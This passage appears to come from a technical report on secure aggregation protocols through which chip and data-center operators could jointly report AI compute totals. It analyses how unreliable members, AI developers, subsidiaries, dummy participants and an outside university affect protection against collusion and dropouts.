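Adding an unreliable member can make a group weaker. Suppose the five example operators admit a sixth that often fails to report. They now have to plan for two dropouts instead of one. To still withstand two colluders when the aggregator may cheat, they would need seven members, but they have only six. A new member should therefore be able to meet the deadline every quarter.

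AI developers could also take part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute capacity of five leading ones. OpenAI and Anthropic could report the chips they rent if the cloud companies left those chips out of their own reports, but the cloud companies would still know roughly what their tenants had used. Epoch AI identifies Google and Amazon as Anthropic's main suppliers, so those two could together estimate most of Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's report would still help hide other figures from Meta or Oracle, but it would add little protection against Google and Amazon if they colluded. A developer that ran its own data centers would be a better addition.

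Counting subsidiaries separately adds no protection and can weaken it. Suppose the group consists of A, B and C, and B reports as three subsidiaries. B knows its own three figures and can subtract them from the total to learn that A and C together did 4,600 units. If the group sets a threshold of 3 because it appears to have five members, B's subsidiaries hold enough shares to rebuild everyone's keys and self-masks. B would then need only the masked reports from the aggregator to read A's and C's figures. With direct threshold sharing, B could read both figures without any help. Subsidiaries of one company should submit a single report and hold a single share of each secret.

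Dummy operators that always report zero don't hide anything either. If A and B added three of them to reach a minimum count of five, the total would still be 5,300, and A could still subtract its own figure to get B's. A dummy that reported a random number would hide B's figure, but it would make the total wrong by that number.

An outside body that reports zero can still help by holding shares and signing survivor lists. In the table, withstanding one colluder and two dropouts takes five members if the aggregator is honest but curious, and six if it may cheat. The sixth is needed only to keep two conflicting lists from both passing, so a university could fill that place. If two operators dropped out, the other three and the university could still reach the threshold of 4, and the total would include at least two honest figures. The university would have to be independent of the aggregator.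 If it and one operator both colluded with the aggregator, each could sign two lists, making eight signatures in all, enough for two lists of four.
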